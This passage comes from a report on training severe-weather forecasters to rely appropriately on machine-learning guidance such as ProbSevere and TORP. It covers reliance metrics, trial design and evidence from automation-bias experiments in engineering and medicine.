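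A refresher before the season would help forecasters stay current. An hour is probably enough for one product, with ten minutes on the notice, 40 on replayed cases and ten on questions. Most of the replay time should go to cases where the two versions disagree. The local officer can add the refresher to Seasonal Readiness, the existing scheme for preseason lessons. Talks by developers would help too, but CIMSS's version 3 page only has talks to Weather Service forecasters and officers from 2015 to 2022, so an office may have to ask for a new one.

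### How two national centers adopted new models

The Storm Prediction Center has put several machine-learning models into operation for tornadoes, wind, hail and wildfires. Harrison, Jirak and Marsh (2026), in *Lessons Learned from the Development and Implementation of AI Forecast Guidance*, reported that several challenges "potentially slowed" forecasters' adoption of the models in their routines. The talk's published abstract doesn't name the challenges, so it is of limited use to a trainer.

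The opacity of machine learning seems an incomplete explanation for forecasters' hesitancy, though researchers have often blamed it. The 2021 survey described earlier found few differences in how participants judged machine-learning products and other guidance. In the 2022 dissertation, Harrison pointed to more ordinary obstacles: forecasters lack time to help with development, and researchers may not understand operational procedures or know who has the authority to approve a product. Harrison's joint work with the center's forecasters, described earlier, was meant to address these obstacles. It produced one product for lightning and one that imitates severe weather watches.

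Forecasters who hold back until they have seen a product handle a full season may be relying on it appropriately, so slow adoption isn't necessarily a training failure. A trainer who pushed them to move faster could make things worse.

In WFSU's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026), Wallace Hogsett, the National Hurricane Center's science and operations officer, described the 2025 season as one of experimentation. The center and its partners tested new AI weather models before using them for any operational decision. Forecasters began consulting the models alongside their other guidance as they gained experience during the season.

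Hurricane Melissa was the most prominent case. The models disagreed widely about its track, yet the official forecast issued four days before landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles. Google DeepMind's model was the best individual model for Melissa's track, and about as good as the official forecast or slightly better, according to NOAA slides. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reported that it gave forecasters extra confidence to issue unusually aggressive forecasts. Those forecasts turned out well, but one storm can't show whether the confidence was justified, and the center cautioned against judging the models by single events.

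DeepMind's model led the 2025 rankings for both track and intensity. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that, through September 6, 2026, a consensus of several models had the best intensity forecasts, while DeepMind did only about as well as the official forecast. A forecaster who had concluded in 2025 that DeepMind was the best model to follow for intensity would have needed to reconsider within a year.

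Warning offices can also test a product first, then let forecasters watch it, and then use it, but they will find it harder to move as quickly. Hurricane forecasters issue many forecasts for the same storm and soon see how each one turned out, whereas a warning forecaster may work only a few tornadoes a year, some of which nobody reports.

### Keeping the skill to check

Hogsett also argued that experts must keep evaluating the models. Forecasters can do that only if they can still read the weather without the models. Almost every check on the TORP failure sheet requires the forecaster to interpret radar data by eye, so a forecaster who has lost that skill can't use most of the sheet.

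Loss of skill is a different problem from automation bias. In the experiment with photographs of meals, people who saw a wrong suggestion did far worse than people who had no AI. They probably hadn't lost any ability in a single session; they just didn't use it. A forecaster with automation bias would improve as soon as the trainer hid the guidance, but one who had lost the skill would not. Short experiments can't reveal a loss that takes years. To detect it, someone would have to test the same people repeatedly without guidance.

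The loss of skill will probably be modest in warning work, at least for now, because the I-SPIDA cycle still requires forecasters to examine each storm's structure, which gives them practice on every shift. The risk grows if they start skipping that examination whenever the probability is low. New forecasters may be more vulnerable than veterans, because someone who has always had ProbSevere may never fully develop the skill.

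Forecasters can use archived storms to practice working without machine-learning guidance. An office that already runs four simulations a year can hide the machine-learning products in one of them without adding training hours, though forecasters then lose a quarter of their practice with those products. Hiding the products during live weather is riskier. If the guidance corrects a bad decision on three storms in every 100 and causes one on another, removing it for 200 storms would cause about four more bad decisions than it prevents, and one of them could be a missed tornado.

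The yearly session can also test the office as a whole, but eight cases are too few to test individuals. Someone who normally gets 80 percent of cases right will get five or fewer out of eight about one time in five by chance. Even if 15 forecasters each work through eight cases, a drop of less than about ten percentage points between years could still be due to chance. The office should also compare only people who took part in both years. Otherwise, the retirement of two experienced forecasters could look like a loss of skill among those who stayed.

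### Turnover and the 2026–2031 strategy

Many forecasters hired between late 2020 and mid-2025 will have first encountered ProbSevere as version 2. When experienced colleagues leave, they take their knowledge of where each product fails locally with them, unless somebody has written it down. Vacancies also make training harder, because the remaining staff have to cover the warning desk while a colleague trains.

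NOAA's *Office of Modeling and Development (OMD) AI/ML Modeling Strategy (2026-2031)* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2026) offers warning offices little direct help. It covers only that Weather Service office, which builds forecast models. The strategy commits the office to building expertise by training staff, reassigning the current workforce and attracting experienced people through partnerships. It leaves out timelines and resources, and it doesn't mention training for the forecasters who will use the models.

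They do promise to move new models from research to operations faster. In *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting*, Dueben, Bauer and colleagues (2026) expect a similar change across the field. They estimate that this transfer usually takes about a year for weather models, and think modern software methods will allow more continuous updates. However, each update could require another notice, replay and refresher. If three products each change twice a year and each change takes a forecaster 90 minutes to learn, each forecaster will need nine hours of training a year, about as long as the whole human factors track. Offices should ask developers to group their changes into one release before the season, and to issue urgent fixes only for faults that could affect a warning.

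## Measuring whether reliance has improved

Nine hours of training a year is a lot to ask of a forecaster if nobody knows whether it works, and the records that offices keep now can't show whether it does. In the core radar course, the National Weather Service's project leader sends out a regular report on which lessons each student has finished. That report can show that a forecaster passed a quiz on side lobes, but not what they will do when side lobes push TORP's probability to 90 percent on a busy evening.

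### Quiz marks, satisfaction and trust ratings

Quiz marks predict little about later work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) combined 111 correlations from 34 studies of job training in general.

| Measure taken from trainees | Average correlation with later job performance |
|---|---|
| Whether they liked the course | 0.07 |
| Whether they found it useful | 0.18 |
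| Knowledge test right after the course | 0.11 |
| Knowledge test some time later | 0.08 |
| Demonstration of the skill at the end of the course | 0.18 |

Even a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in performance. Several of these averages come from only a few studies, so the order of the rows is uncertain. Correlations were higher when both measures closely matched what the course had taught, which is a reason to test forecasters on storms rather than definitions.

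Trust ratings can miss a change in behaviour. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, people's dependence on an automated adviser rose and fell with its reliability, but their trust ratings stayed the same. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people's ratings of their own reliance explained about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed an AI's advice. People who made more use of the underlying evidence also gave lower ratings. A course that taught forecasters to check the velocity data might therefore lower these ratings while improving their decisions.

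Greater trust in AI can both help and harm decisions. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) tested 223 dermatologists and found that those who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept advice that corrected a mistake, but also more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. The trustworthiness ratings that Cains and colleagues collected from forecasters can't separate these two effects.

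### What to record for each storm

To measure reliance, a trainer needs to know what the forecaster would have done without the guidance. The forecaster therefore gives a decision and a probability before seeing the guidance, then gives a final decision and probability after seeing it. The trainer records both answers and the guidance, and compares all three with what happened. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used a procedure like this, with two or more steps.

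The trainer has to decide in advance what counts as a correct decision. TORP gives a probability, so the trainer needs a cut-off above which the guidance counts as favouring a warning. As in the practice cases, the trainer should score yes-or-no decisions against the two experienced reviewers' verdict, and only the probabilities against whether a tornado occurred.

The dermatologists' results illustrate the counting. Each dermatologist judged 24 images of skin lesions before and after seeing advice, for 5,352 cases in all. The advice was right for 19 of the 24 images.

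| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |
| Both right or both wrong | | Either | 3,399 |

The last row says almost nothing about reliance, because a dermatologist who agrees with the AI from the start may be ignoring it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave such cases out and define two measures from the rest. In a forecaster's terms:

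relative AI reliance = switches to right guidance / cases with a wrong first judgement and right guidance

relative self-reliance = refusals to switch to wrong guidance / cases with a right first judgement and wrong guidance

For the dermatologists, relative AI reliance was 139 / 1,384, or 10 percent, and relative self-reliance was 487 / 569, or 86 percent. They usually kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong, but rarely corrected a wrong first answer when the advice was right. The final answer and the advice were both right or both wrong in 67 percent of cases, so a simple count of agreement would have hidden this pattern. Küper and colleagues also counted any answer near the middle of the scale as wrong, so some of the "wrong" first answers were only hesitant. A trainer also needs a rule for scoring undecided forecasters, and should write it down before the test.

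Neither measure is likely to reach 100 percent. As Schemmer and colleagues point out, people can learn to recognise systematic errors but not random ones. If TORP gives a wrong probability and nothing on the screen indicates the error, training can't raise the score on that storm.

### Seventy disagreements

Suppose a group of forecasters works through a set of storms. In 40 cases their first judgement is wrong and the guidance is right, and in 30 cases their first judgement is right and the guidance is wrong. The table gives invented results before training and after each of two courses. One course teaches forecasters when the guidance fails, while the other only persuades them that it is good.

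| | Switched to right guidance (of 40) | Held out against wrong guidance (of 30) | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Total correct (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 18 | 50% | 60% | 38 |
| After good training | 24 | 24 | 60% | 80% | 48 |
| After training that only raises trust | 28 | 12 | 70% | 40% | 40 |

The course that only raises trust still increases the number of correct decisions, from 38 to 40. A trainer who looked only at that number would call the course a modest success, but forecasters now follow wrong guidance 18 times out of 30, up from 12. They would also have got 40 right by following the guidance every time without checking the radar.

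In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But the explanations made people follow the advice more whether it was right or wrong, and there was no sign that people had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

The total also depends on the mix of cases. If the guidance were right in more than four of every five disagreements, the course that only raises trust would produce more correct decisions than the good one, because forecasters would have few wrong probabilities to reject. An office might accept that tradeoff, provided the remaining errors weren't missed tornadoes, but it should at least know that it is making one. A trainer should therefore report both measures along with the total, and estimate the mix on shift separately.

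Training may also complicate the measurement by improving forecasters' first judgements. Forecasters who get better at reading radar will get the easy storms right unaided, so their remaining wrong first judgements will be on hard storms. Relative AI reliance could then fall even though every forecaster has improved. Comparing final decisions across all the storms guards against this.

### Separating how often from how well

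*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a measure that separates two reasons for poor results. People may follow the guidance too often or too rarely, or they may follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases.

The method compares real forecasters with an ideal forecaster who sees the same evidence. If every error in the guidance leaves a visible sign, the ideal forecaster gets all 70 decisions right by following the guidance 40 times. Before training, the real forecasters followed it 32 times, 20 rightly and 12 wrongly, and got 38 decisions right overall. A second ideal forecaster must also follow the guidance 32 times but can choose the storms. This forecaster would follow it only when it is right, miss the other eight storms where it is right, and get 62 decisions right. Following the guidance at the wrong rate therefore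 accounts for eight of the real forecasters' wrong decisions, and poor choice of storms accounts for the other 24 (62 minus 38).

| | Times followed | Correct | Best possible at that rate | Lost through the rate | Lost through the choice of storms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32 | 38 | 62 | 8 | 24 |
| After good training | 30 | 48 | 60 | 10 | 12 |
| After training that only raises trust | 46 | 40 | 64 | 6 | 24 |

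Good training halves the losses from choosing poorly when to follow the guidance, even though forecasters follow it slightly less often than before. Raising their trust brings the rate at which they follow it a little closer to the ideal but doesn't help them choose when to follow it.

Guo and colleagues call the two losses reliance loss and discrimination loss. They divide each by the most that people and AI could gain by working together. Here that is 30 decisions, the ideal 70 minus the 40 that anyone could get by always following the guidance. Discrimination loss therefore falls from 80 to 40 percent of that gain after good training. An office can use the same calculation with errors weighted by severity, for example by counting a missed tornado as three times as bad as a false alarm.

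The ideal score of 70 is probably too generous. If six of the 30 wrong probabilities look exactly like right ones, the highest achievable score is 64, which requires following the guidance 46 times. Forecasters also follow it 46 times after the course that only raises trust. Their reliance would therefore look perfect if judged by rate alone, even though they would still be making 24 avoidable errors.

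Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an earlier experiment that used questions from a law school admission test. People followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

### Measuring shifts in probability

A forecaster may move from 20 to 40 percent after seeing TORP without changing the decision to warn. The two reliance ratios ignore such a shift, but weight of advice captures it:

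weight of advice = (final probability − first probability) / (guidance probability − first probability)

If the forecaster starts at 20 percent, sees 60 percent from the guidance and ends at 40 percent, the forecaster has moved 20 of the 40 points toward the guidance, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the forecaster ignored the guidance, and 1 means the forecaster adopted it outright. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) covers 129 datasets, in which people moved 32 percent of the way toward advice that seemed poor and 48 percent toward advice that seemed good.

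Professionals can produce these numbers without much trouble. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, Bruun, White and colleagues (2022) asked 283 palliative care clinicians for the chance that each of five patients would survive two weeks. All the clinicians then saw the same advice, but half believed it came from an algorithm and half believed it came from another clinician. The first group gave the advice an average weight of 0.44, and the second gave it 0.31. The weight also varied with the probability in the advice, so storms used before and after training should have similar guidance values.

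The formula gives meaningless weights when the first judgement and the guidance nearly coincide. For example, a forecaster who starts at 50 percent, sees 52 and ends at 58 has a weight of 4. Bruun and colleagues capped values at 1 and dropped cases with no gap between the two. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) included only gaps of at least five units in one of its summaries, a sensible minimum for storm probabilities too. A middling average may also conceal a mixture of responses, a warning cited in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. If half the forecasters ignore TORP and half copy it, the average weight is 0.5, even though no one has combined TORP's guidance with their own judgement.

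The trainer should calculate the weight separately for sound and misleading guidance and look for a wider gap between the two after training, because a higher weight isn't better in itself. Among the dermatologists, the average weight was only slightly higher for right advice than for wrong advice, and both rounded to 0.1. Even for sound guidance, the ideal weight is usually below 1 because the forecaster may have evidence that the model lacks.

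### How much could be chance

In the worked example, the share of wrong probabilities that forecasters resisted rose from 18 of 30 to 24 of 30. That looks like a large gain, but the standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 30 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 0.115

The gain of 0.20 is about 1.7 standard errors, short of the roughly two usually needed for statistical significance. Plausible values range from a slight loss to a gain of more than 0.40. The rise in correct switches, from 20 to 24 of 40, is less than one standard error.

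This calculation assumes that all the cases are independent, and they aren't. A stubborn forecaster tends to hold out on every storm, so six answers from one person say less than one answer from each of six people. When different people are in the two groups, a rough correction multiplies the number of cases needed by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of relevant cases per forecaster and *ρ* measures how alike one person's answers are.

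A trial needs about 79 independent cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 80 percent. Each case must be a storm for which the guidance was wrong and the forecaster's first judgement was right. Suppose each forecaster sees ten storms with misleading guidance and judges six correctly at first, providing six usable cases. With *ρ* at 0.2, which is only a guess, the correction doubles the requirement to 158 cases, or 27 forecasters, per group. Few offices could supply the 54 forecasters needed for both groups, so a trial of this size has to involve several offices.

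### A trial that could answer the question

The trial needs a comparison group that spends the same number of hours on another warning topic. A before-and-after comparison in one office can't separate the effect of the course from the effects of practice, a busy spring or a new software version.

| Time | Trained group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Test on storm set A or B | Same |
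| Weeks 2–3 | Reliance training | Training on another topic |
| Week 4 | Test on the set not yet seen | Same |
| Six months later | Test on new set C | Same, followed by the reliance training |

A computer should assign forecasters to the groups at random, in small blocks within each office, so that neither group ends up with all the veterans. Bruun and colleagues used blocks of four, six and eight. Forecasters at the same desk will talk, though, and may pass some of the training on to the comparison group. Assigning whole offices avoids this but requires many more forecasters, because people in one office tend to resemble one another.

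Sets A and B should match in the kinds of failure, the guidance values and the difficulty of the radar picture. Half of each group takes A first and the other half takes B first, so that any chance difference between the sets cancels out. Twenty-five storms, ten of them with misleading guidance, would take 75 minutes at three minutes each. Forecasters should get no feedback until the trial ends, because feedback would also train the comparison group.

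Some of the test storms with misleading guidance should involve failures that the course didn't cover. If the course covered side lobes and squall-line shear, for example, the test could include a storm with blank dual-polarization data. Forecasters who improve only on the failures they studied have learned to recognize those particular failures, which may still be useful. If they also improve on the others, they have probably learned to check the evidence more generally. As in practice, a few storms should look like failures but have sound guidance.

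Asking for a first judgement may change how people treat the guidance, as forcing did in some of the experiments described earlier. The trainer should therefore add a few storms in which forecasters see the guidance from the start. Without a first judgement, the trainer can't calculate the two ratios for these storms, but can compare how often each group is right when the guidance is misleading.

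The retest after six months matters because forecasters may take the course in March and need what it taught in August. The retest should use the same version of the product, from archived output if the live version has changed.

The analysis has to allow for differences between storms as well as between people. If everyone sees the same ten misleading storms, a good result may reflect those ten and no others. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, from brain imaging, treats both people and test items as samples from larger populations, and *Intuitive Logic Revisited* makes the same case for reasoning problems. For storms, the model could be

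log odds of a correct final decision = *a* + *b* × *T* + *u* + *v*

Here *T* is 1 for trained forecasters and 0 for the others, *b* is the effect of training, *u* is each forecaster's tendency, and *v* is each storm's difficulty. The analyst fits the model once to the storms where the guidance could have corrected the forecaster, and again to those where it could have misled them. A rise from 60 to 80 percent increases the odds from 1.5 to 4, so *b* is roughly 1.

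Using more storms increases statistical power, as does using more forecasters. In *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, such as 40 people responding to 40 items. Those experiments measure much smaller effects, so the number doesn't apply to studies of warnings, but drawing each forecaster's ten misleading storms from a pool of 40 would still be wise.

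The participants should be working warning forecasters. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, often doing tasks unrelated to their own skills. The organisers should also state beforehand what counts as success. A reasonable standard is a clear rise in relative self-reliance with little or no fall in relative AI reliance.

### What real warnings can add

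Trials show what forecasters can do after training, but checking whether they do it on shift requires warning records, which cover real storms and workloads and forecasters who aren't being tested.

But the archive doesn't record what the forecaster thought before seeing TORP's guidance. Suppose that TORP gave a 60 percent probability of a tornado, the forecaster issued a warning and no tornado followed. The forecaster may have abandoned a sound judgement because of TORP, or may have decided to warn before looking at it. TORP was misleading only in the first case, but the record is the same in both. Asking the forecaster later helps little, since people who know the outcome tend to remember having expected it.

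The office can still answer narrower questions from its records if it saves the guidance as it appeared at the time. It could list every storm in which TORP's probability jumped above 80 percent when the velocity data were noisy, and count how many received a tornado warning before and after the course. A drop from 12 of 20 to 6 of 20 would be encouraging. The office would also have to count warnings on storms with high probabilities and clean data, because a similar drop there would mean that forecasters were ignoring TORP altogether.

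A quiet season or a software upgrade can change measured reliance in the same way training can. If a region trains its offices one after another in random order, the offices still waiting show what would have happened without the course. Pooling data from the offices also gives a larger sample, since a single office may see only a few relevant storms in a year.

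## What the evidence says about the effect of training

The forecaster experiments described so far, and the two below, did not compare forecasters trained to use a product with others given the same product without the training. They therefore provide no direct evidence that training improves reliance on machine-learning guidance. Studies in other fields have come closer to this comparison, and their results suggest that people who practise with failures are less likely to miss the same kind of failure soon afterwards. It is much less clear whether the benefit lasts for months, or whether people also start to reject good advice.

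### Forecasters in the testbeds

The most detailed record of forecasters working with automated hazard probabilities comes from four spring experiments in Norman. *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) reports 30 Weather Service participants from 2014 to 2017, or 27 different people, since three came back for a second year. Each spent a week at the testbed, mainly learning the software on the first day, and worked on both archived and live storms.

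From 2015, the software outlined each storm and used ProbSevere to suggest a probability of severe weather. Forecasters could accept the outline and the probability, change either one, or start from scratch. They used the suggested probabilities about 5 percent of the time in 2016 and about 30 percent in 2017. Karstens and colleagues think the increase was likely due to a change in the guidance. In 2016, the software lowered a storm's probability in a straight line to zero by the end of the forecast, whereas in 2017 machine-learning models predicted how it would change.

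The increase shows that forecasters used the guidance more often, but not that they used it on the right storms. The archived storms, most of the participants and parts of the software also changed between the two years.

Some of the forecasters' choices look sensible. In 2015, an algorithm that searched for rotation outlined so many areas that forecasters deleted its outlines and drew their own. They also tended to leave weaker storms to the automation and take full control of the most dangerous ones. They seem to have developed these habits by using the tools for a few days, so an untrained comparison group would also learn something during a trial.

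Harrison (2018), in *Correcting, Improving, and Verifying Automated Guidance in a New Warning Paradigm*, examined what the nine forecasters in 2017 added to the automation. They issued 2,428 probability plumes for archived storms. Harrison then removed some or all of the forecasters' changes from each plume and rescored it.

| Version of the plume | Share containing a severe weather report |
|---|---|
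| As the forecaster issued it | 75% |
| Without the forecaster's enlargement of the area | 69% |
| Without any of the forecaster's changes | 70% |

Harrison concludes that forecasters improved on the automation, especially at longer lead times. But the overall gain disappears without the enlargements, and a bigger area catches more reports whoever draws it. The plumes came from only 186 storm outlines, about 13 plumes each, so a difference of five percentage points could easily be chance. Even the version without changes covered only storms that forecasters had chosen, so the comparison can't show how well they decided which storms to warn on.

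The forecasters typically raised the suggested probabilities by about 3 percentage points. Harrison judged the accuracy of both the suggested probabilities and the forecasters' own by comparing them with the probability ProbSevere later gave the same storm. By that standard, a forecaster who correctly rejected a wrong ProbSevere value would look inaccurate. Forecasters had few chances to do this, because ProbSevere gave nearly all the storms in these forecasts a probability above 90 percent.

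This experiment included something like training, since the forecasters received verification results for the automated guidance. But they got the new probability predictions at the same time, and no group received only one of the two, so any effect of the verification results can't be separated from the effect of the better guidance.

Other testbed work has the same gap. In the 2022 Warn-on-Forecast experiment, everyone who had the machine-learning guidance got the same short overview, and the 2021 TORP trial had no comparison group. The scores in *The Tornado Probability Algorithm*, and those that Flora and colleagues report for past ensemble forecasts, measure only how well the models perform. Forecasters have more to gain from relying well on a better product, but they still have to recognise the storms where it is wrong.

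### Practice with an aid that fails

In some of the most relevant training experiments, psychologists in Berlin asked engineering students to manage the air supply of a simulated spacecraft with the help of an automated aid. When something broke, the aid normally raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. Students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but they had to click to see each one, and it disappeared after ten seconds. They also had two side tasks. This resembles one part of warning work, where the evidence is available but takes effort to examine.

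In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested 24 students and excluded one who had not followed the instructions. All the students first learned to find faults by hand. The researchers then told them that the diagnostic aid might fail and that they should check it. During practice, the aid caught all ten faults for half of the students but missed two of the ten for the others.

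In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| Error in the test | Students only told about failures | Students who practised with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

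The first row shows a large reduction in over-reliance. The groups were tiny (the percentages are consistent with 8 of 10 students in one and 2 of 11 in the other), so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The benefit didn't carry over to wrong diagnoses. Students who had practised with missed faults looked at the system more often while the aid was silent, clicking about 19 times a minute instead of 14, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully. In an earlier experiment described by Bahner and colleagues, students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but paid no more attention when the aid was silent.

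For a forecaster, a missed fault is like a tornado to which TORP gives a low probability, and a wrong diagnosis is like a 90 percent probability caused by side lobes. A forecaster who has practised only with false alarms may still trust low probabilities too much, so the practice cases need both kinds of error, even if the office cares more about one of them.

In the second row of the table, students who had only been told about failures caught up after one miss. They seem to have learned about as much from a single real failure as the other students did from the practice sessions, so practice mainly helped students avoid the first mistake. That would be valuable in warning work, where the first mistake might be a missed tornado. Forecasters also can't count on learning from such a mistake, because a weak tornado at night may go unreported.

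In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used the same kind of simulation to see how people behave after a long run of correct advice. They trained 88 engineering students and warned them to check the aid. Half saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the test session. The aid then gave every student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed it.

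| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, an earlier failure cut the error rate from 20 percent to 5 percent. Nearly all of that difference came from the short session. After 20 correct diagnoses, or about two hours, the groups differed by only one student. The errors are too few to show that the effect faded, and Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses. But the possibility still matters for training, since a forecaster may go for months between failures.

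The students' checking habits lasted better. Over the two hours, those who had seen a failure looked at 97 percent of the evidence needed to check each correct diagnosis, compared with 92 percent for the others, and did not take significantly longer to decide. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the failure and recovered only partly before the next one.

Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every display they needed to see that it was wrong, but four of those five apparently hadn't taken in what they were looking at. A forecaster could likewise open the velocity data and fail to notice the noise. In practice sessions, forecasters should therefore say what they see in the data, not just tick a box to confirm that they looked.

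Neither experiment measured how often students rejected a correct diagnosis, so the effect on under-reliance is unknown. The failure and the test also came on the same day.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this kind of research, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. The Berlin results support this in the sense that neither eliminated the bias, but they also show that practice can make some of the errors less common. Instructions alone were less effective. The researchers had told every student to check the aid, but about three-quarters of those in the 2008 experiment still followed the wrong diagnosis. A lesson that tells forecasters to "use TORP with caution" is unlikely to work better.

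### Lessons on where a model errs

Later experiments used machine-learning models and tried to teach people which cases the models got wrong. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag asked crowd workers to answer questions about written passages with an AI's help. In training, workers answered a selected question, then saw how they and the AI had done and what similar questions had in common. They also wrote a rule about whether to trust the AI on those questions.

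About half of the workers correctly identified where the AI went wrong, and those workers performed better afterwards. This isn't strong evidence that the lesson caused the improvement, because people who can work out a model's weaknesses may be better at the task anyway. The other half drew the wrong lesson from examples chosen to make the pattern clear, which is a more useful finding for trainers. Trainers should ask forecasters to state the pattern in their own words before moving on, and correct any mistakes.

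*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is a follow-up study that gave people written rules instead of leaving them to guess. The researchers first recorded how people did a task alone and when they chose to use the AI. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model described each group, and these descriptions became the lesson.

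The algorithm chose groups by how much a rule would help:

gain = errors with people's usual reliance − errors if they followed the rule

A good way to choose topics for a forecasting lesson is to compare how many errors each lesson would prevent, because a product's worst failures aren't necessarily the ones that mislead forecasters. In an invented example, an office reviews 40 decisions about storms more than 140 kilometres from the radar. TORP does badly on these storms, but the forecasters already ignore it, so teaching them to ignore it wouldn't reduce their 10 errors. On 40 squall-line storms, they make 14 errors with their usual reliance on TORP and would make 9 if they ignored it. The squall-line lesson would prevent five errors, so it should come first even if TORP is worse at long range.

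The lesson helped people look for traffic lights in noisy images, making them 5.2 percent more accurate than people without it. It had no effect in the only other task, which was answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Everyone had already seen figures for how well people and the AI performed, so the gain on traffic lights was in addition to any benefit from those figures.

Perhaps the rules worked better for images because people could see the warning signs, such as poor visibility, whereas a hard question may look much like an easy one. If so, lessons on side lobes and redrawn outlines have a better chance of working than lessons on missing storm reports, which forecasters can't see on the screen. This explanation is a guess based on only two tasks. We also can't tell from the improvement in accuracy whether the lesson reduced over-reliance or under-reliance, because accuracy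 reflects both.

### Doctors who had taken an AI course

A trial from the summer of 2025 is sometimes relevant to arguments that training doesn't work. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half received its original suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

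The first group scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 percent, and the gap after adjustment was 14 percentage points. Only half of the second group's suggestions contained errors, so the gap on the three cases with errors may have been about twice as large. The physicians didn't have to look at the suggestions, but about 70 percent of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

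Twenty hours of training didn't make these physicians immune to bad advice, but because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. The trial also compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without advice. Some of the gap could therefore come from right advice helping the physicians who received it, so the paper goes too far in attributing all of it to automation bias. The trial also can't show whether the course made physicians reject good suggestions, or how long its effects lasted.

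*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial with 60 participants, all trained in using LLMs. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students that began with a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The paper's background section still calls research on automation bias at that stage of training limited.

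The physicians' course was also more general than the lessons a forecaster needs. It covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output. The forecasting equivalent would be a course on machine learning in general, with little about side lobes or the western states. A poor result from a general course would not rule out a benefit from a more specific one.

### How far the results apply to warnings

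Warning forecasters know far more about storms than the students knew about spacecraft. Many other experiments have also used laypeople, including the machine-learning literacy experiments in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022). Research on doctors suggests that expertise helps but does not solve the problem.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

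| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the beginners, but still got more than half of those cases wrong. A course that presents only a product's successes has much the same effect as the ten correct suggestions the radiologists saw first, even if the trainer doesn't intend it.

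*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, similarly found that residents with more radiology training were much less prone to automation bias, with an odds ratio of 0.09. If the less trained residents had followed bad advice half the time, the more trained residents would have followed it about 8 percent of the time. However, only 20 residents took part, and they read descriptions of the images instead of viewing them.

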